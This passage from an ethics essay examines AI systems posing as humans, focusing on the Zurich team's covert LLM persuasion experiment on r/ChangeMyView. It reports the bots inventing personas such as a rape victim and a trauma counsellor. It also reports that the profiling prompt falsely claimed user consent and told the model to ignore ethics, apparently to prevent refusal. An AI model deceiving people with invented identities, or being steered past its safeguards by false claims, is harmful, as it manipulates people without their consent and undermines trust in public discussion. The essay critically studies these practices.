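The same model could do all four jobs. Few people would object to the first two, so the ability to pass as human can't be wrong in itself. The volunteer knew that one of the two partners was a machine and agreed to guess which. Readers of the novel know that the character doesn't exist, however real the letters sound. They may wrongly believe that the novelist wrote every word, but that is a separate objection about authorship.

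The fraudster never agreed to anything, but is trying to rob someone and can end the deception by giving up. A close parallel is the honeypot, a system that security researchers leave exposed so that they can watch attackers break in. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, point out that honeypots reveal existing attackers rather than create new ones. They still want researchers to isolate the system so that nobody else gets hurt. The bank should likewise make sure its bot never answers a confused customer who has rung the wrong number.

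The hidden adviser is the hardest case. Suppose someone asks a forum whether to leave a secure job and train as a nurse. A bot passing as human correctly works out that they can't afford it for another year, and they take its advice. A consequentialist would find little to criticise except the risk that people will trust one another less if they find out. Immanuel Kant would have objected even if nobody ever found out. He argued that someone who makes a lying promise treats the other person in a way they could not possibly agree to. On this view, the forum's user has a complaint because the bot's owner chose for them whom they were talking to.

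The complaint is more serious when the user relies on the false identity as evidence. The sums are correct whether a person or a bot does them. But if the bot adds that it retrained at forty and never regretted it, the user will reasonably count this as evidence, even though it is worthless. Labeling an argument as AI-generated also seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is, so the owner could usually have presented the same sums without hiding that they came from a bot.

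Other members of the forum also have an interest. They rely on a general expectation that accounts belong to people, and each hidden bot makes that expectation less reliable, even before anyone discovers the bot. Someone who trusts a forum full of undetected bots feels secure without good reason. One user's consent therefore would not settle the matter in a public discussion, although it does in a private chat window.

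### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment in 2024 and 2025 that raised all these issues. They ran it on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, where people post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a mark called a delta. Volunteer moderators enforce the forum's rules, which forbid undisclosed AI-generated comments.

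From November 2024 to March 2025, the team posted comments written by language models from accounts that looked like ordinary users'. Its draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how the researchers randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote in the community's style. The system produced 16 candidate replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. The account usually waited at least ten minutes before posting the chosen reply. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

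The team's prompt for inferring users' traits falsely told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and told it not to worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media printed the prompt in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The team presumably feared that the model would refuse otherwise.

Many of the comments included invented personal histories. CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the moderators' announcement to the forum, lists the personas of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes another account that claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy.

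A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers did not follow this advice, which was not binding. The moderators also say that the committee had reviewed a plan to use values-based arguments, and that the team switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

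The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after collecting the data. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the principal investigator a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. On 26 April the moderators told the forum. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Within days the researchers had decided not to publish. They had also apologised by late May, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

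### What the experiment measured

The draft gives the share of comments in each condition that earned a delta.

| Author of the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised model | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic model | 17% | 12–23% |
| Model trained on the community's style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

Profiling the users, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no detectable difference. The model trained to sound like a member of the forum did worst. That could mean a familiar style doesn't persuade, but this condition also used a different mix of models.

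The comparison with human users is weaker than it looks. The human figure includes careless one-line replies as well as serious attempts, whereas each machine comment had been chosen over 15 others. In Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, Alpert and Adams also criticise the team for not controlling for trolls or other people's bots, some of which may have awarded deltas. A delta records what someone conceded at the time, and the researchers could not follow up to see whether people had really changed their minds.

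Reports of the experiment's size differ because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,783 | Comments that the researchers said their accounts had posted, often given as "about 1,700" |
| 1,532 | Comments in the archive that the moderators later released |
| 1,061 | Posts that the team had commented on, according to its draft |
| 478 | Posts left in the analysis after the team excluded those that had since been deleted |

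The archive is probably smaller than the full total because hundreds of comments disappeared from Reddit when the story broke. It covers 1,515 discussions, more than the draft's 1,061 posts, most likely because the team wrote the draft while the experiment was still running and because the archive includes comments on four other forums. Sen and colleagues' figure of 404 discussions matches none of these and looks like a mistake. The number of accounts also varies. The team started with 34, but Reddit hid the comments of 21 of them within two weeks, which left 13.

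The exclusions matter because the team dropped 55 per cent of the posts. The researchers reported 137 deltas in all, or 7.7 per cent of 1,783 comments. That is less than half the rate in the two best conditions, but almost three times the human rate. The lower figure may understate how persuasive the models were, since it could include comments that Reddit had hidden from everyone.

The study's most serious gap is that every condition hid the use of AI. The team risked the forum's trust to study hidden persuasion, but without a group of comments labelled as AI, it could not measure how much passing as human contributed to the models' success.

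In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 released comments. In 42.9 per cent, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a past trauma. In 64.7 per cent, it appealed to personal experience. No comment had a human author, so all these claims were false. The researchers used a language model to label the comments and found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of its identity labels.

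The Decoder suggests that the false identities were part of the personalised condition. But random assignment would have put only about a third of the posts in that condition, so the other models probably invented lives as well. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether the claims helped change anyone's mind, but they show that the forum's users were often weighing testimony from people who didn't exist, which is the worse form of the hidden adviser.

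### The researchers' defence

The researchers defended themselves in the forum, arguing that earlier experiments were artificial because the participants were paid and knew they were being studied. They said that only people who suspect nothing behave as they would with a real propagandist. Their accounts posted 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily comments, and the forum's users had asked to hear arguments against their own views. According to the draft, no user suggested that a machine had written the comments, which the team took as a reason for platforms to build better defences.

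The team had a point about realism, since someone who has just read a consent form about persuasion may well argue differently. But r/ChangeMyView is a poor stand-in for the places where propagandists work. The team called it an ethical setting because its users want to be challenged, and that also makes the results weak evidence about people who don't.

In The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the Oxford bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou accepted that research of high social value can sometimes justify deception, but she called informed consent a cornerstone of research ethics. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst said researchers may proceed without consent only if the study carries no more risk than daily life, no other method can answer the question,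 and the knowledge is worth having. She said they must afterwards tell participants what happened and let them withdraw their data.

The Zurich experiment meets these conditions poorly. Hurst thought the invented trauma therapist probably meant that the experiment was not low-risk, since a stranger's story of abuse can distress a reader who has been abused. The experiment also had no comparison group, which makes its findings less valuable. The participants learned of it from the moderators, after the team had drafted its results. However, Hurst admitted that an ethics committee might not have foreseen the false identities.

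Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers ask a school before they study its pupils. The moderators say they would have refused, but that doesn't excuse the failure to ask, since the point of asking is to let them refuse. One of them, Logan MacGregor, had joined because the forum felt like "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". MacGregor thought the researchers were well-meaning and right about the dangers of AI, but still felt violated.

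The moderators also pointed to an alternative used by OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without posting anything. This avoids deceiving the forum's users, but it can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* suggested a better approach, borrowed from the philosopher Sissela Bok. Researchers could ask a community to approve a kind of deception in advance without saying when it will happen. If members agreed that some accounts might be machines at some point in the next year, they would still not know which comments to suspect. Asking would make some members warier, though, and the community might refuse.

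### Persuasion with consent

Other researchers have studied covert influence on people who had agreed to take part. Velez and colleagues ran an experiment in which an assistant secretly argued for a policy over eight weeks. Participants knew from the start that they might see persuasive material, and software alerted the team to any conversation that looked unsafe. Eight weeks is long enough for people to stop thinking about a consent form, so the design kept some of the realism that the Zurich team wanted.

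*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes a study that hid the model's incentive from participants, which the researchers called "authorized deception". They obtained consent to the procedure, avoided high-stakes subjects such as self-harm, and revealed the incentive at the end. In the study for *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), people consented to take part and could stop at any time, but learned only afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a contest between human and machine persuaders in a quiz. Afterwards, the researchers told participants whether their persuader was a human or a machine and gave them the correct answers where these were known.

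The consent in these studies was incomplete, because someone who agrees to an experiment on persuasion has not exactly agreed to mistake a program for a person. But the participants knew they were in an experiment, they could leave, and no bystanders read the conversations, so most of what was wrong with the Zurich study does not apply to these.

Consent doesn't make a study harmless. Sen and colleagues cite an experiment in which answering survey questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3 per cent. The effect mostly vanished when the survey offered an ordinary explanation beside each theory. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, the researchers warned in the consent form that information in the study might be inaccurate, and also corrected the model's false claims afterwards.

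### Whether to publish the results

The moderators wanted the results suppressed because publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to experiment on communities without asking. The university replied that the insights were important and the risks small. Refusing to publish can't undo the deception, and if the findings could protect people, suppressing them would waste the experiment's only benefit.

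Separating credit from information resolves part of this disagreement. A journal article advances the researchers' careers, so refusing to publish it removes a reason to repeat the experiment. The public can still have the information, and in this case largely did, since the draft circulated and Reddit let the moderators release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed could then study the models' tactics without deceiving anyone, and other scientists can check their work. The drawback is that the persuasion rates still circulate in news reports, but no journal has made the researchers explain their exclusions or share their full data.

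This treatment suits experiments in which the researchers knowingly broke a community's rules and ignored an ethics committee's advice. Extending it to every study with an ethical flaw would be a mistake, because editors would then have to judge disputed cases in which the researchers had acted in good faith.

### Standards for research of this kind

Sen and colleagues would borrow standards from medical challenge trials, in which doctors infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine. They use the term "social challenge studies" for research that deliberately exposes people or communities to a social risk, such as deception or the loss of privacy. Doctors in a challenge trial have to show that no safer method would work, use the lowest dose that gives an answer, and stop the infection from spreading to outsiders. A researcher using bots could follow the same rules by posting only as many comments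 as the statistical analysis needs, not inventing traumas for the bots, and using a closed forum whose members have all consented.

Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may need to include community consultation, disclosure of AI authorship and a ban on impersonating identities in places meant for debate. A strict disclosure rule would forbid the experiment that Bok's idea would allow, in which members agree beforehand not to be told which participants are machines. An exception would be reasonable for communities that have voted for it, but the ban on false identities should still apply, because people who agree to meet some machines have not agreed to comfort a made-up victim of abuse.

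None of this will help if researchers can ignore it. The Zurich committee gave sound advice a year before the scandal, but had no power to enforce it. Many projects may get no advice at all. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9 per cent of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Most research that only reads public posts needs little supervision, but a university could reasonably require binding approval before researchers post as invented people.

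Stricter rules for universities would not apply to companies. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research condemned the Zurich experiment but thought companies were probably running many more like it with less oversight. It also warned that platforms use such scandals as an excuse to shut out independent researchers. The coalition therefore wants regulators to support transparency about experiments on the public, whoever runs them.

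### Which research these objections reach

These objections apply most directly to testing models on people, one of the four activities that count as continuing research. In a hidden experiment, the researchers deceive people themselves, so they can't blame a fraudster or argue that someone else would have done it. The objection is to testing people who haven't agreed, so it doesn't apply to the Turing tests by Jones and Bergen, whose judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine.

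Work that makes models seem more human is harder to judge. Dennett would discourage all of it, and Walsh's design rule would prohibit most of its products. But a model that plays a patient for students to practise on doesn't deceive those who know what it is, so the deception objection applies only to products that depend on users not knowing. It does apply to a developer who trains a companion chatbot to insist that it is human. It would be fair to ask researchers in this area to name a use that would still work if the model were labelled as an AI.

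Publishing a method or a set of weights deceives nobody. If someone later uses the weights to run a model that poses as a person, the publisher's share of the blame depends on what they could have foreseen, as it does with fraud. The objections about deception and consent barely apply to research that makes models better at conversation. For example, an AI tutor that remembers what a pupil found difficult last week misleads no one, as long as the pupil knows it is a machine.
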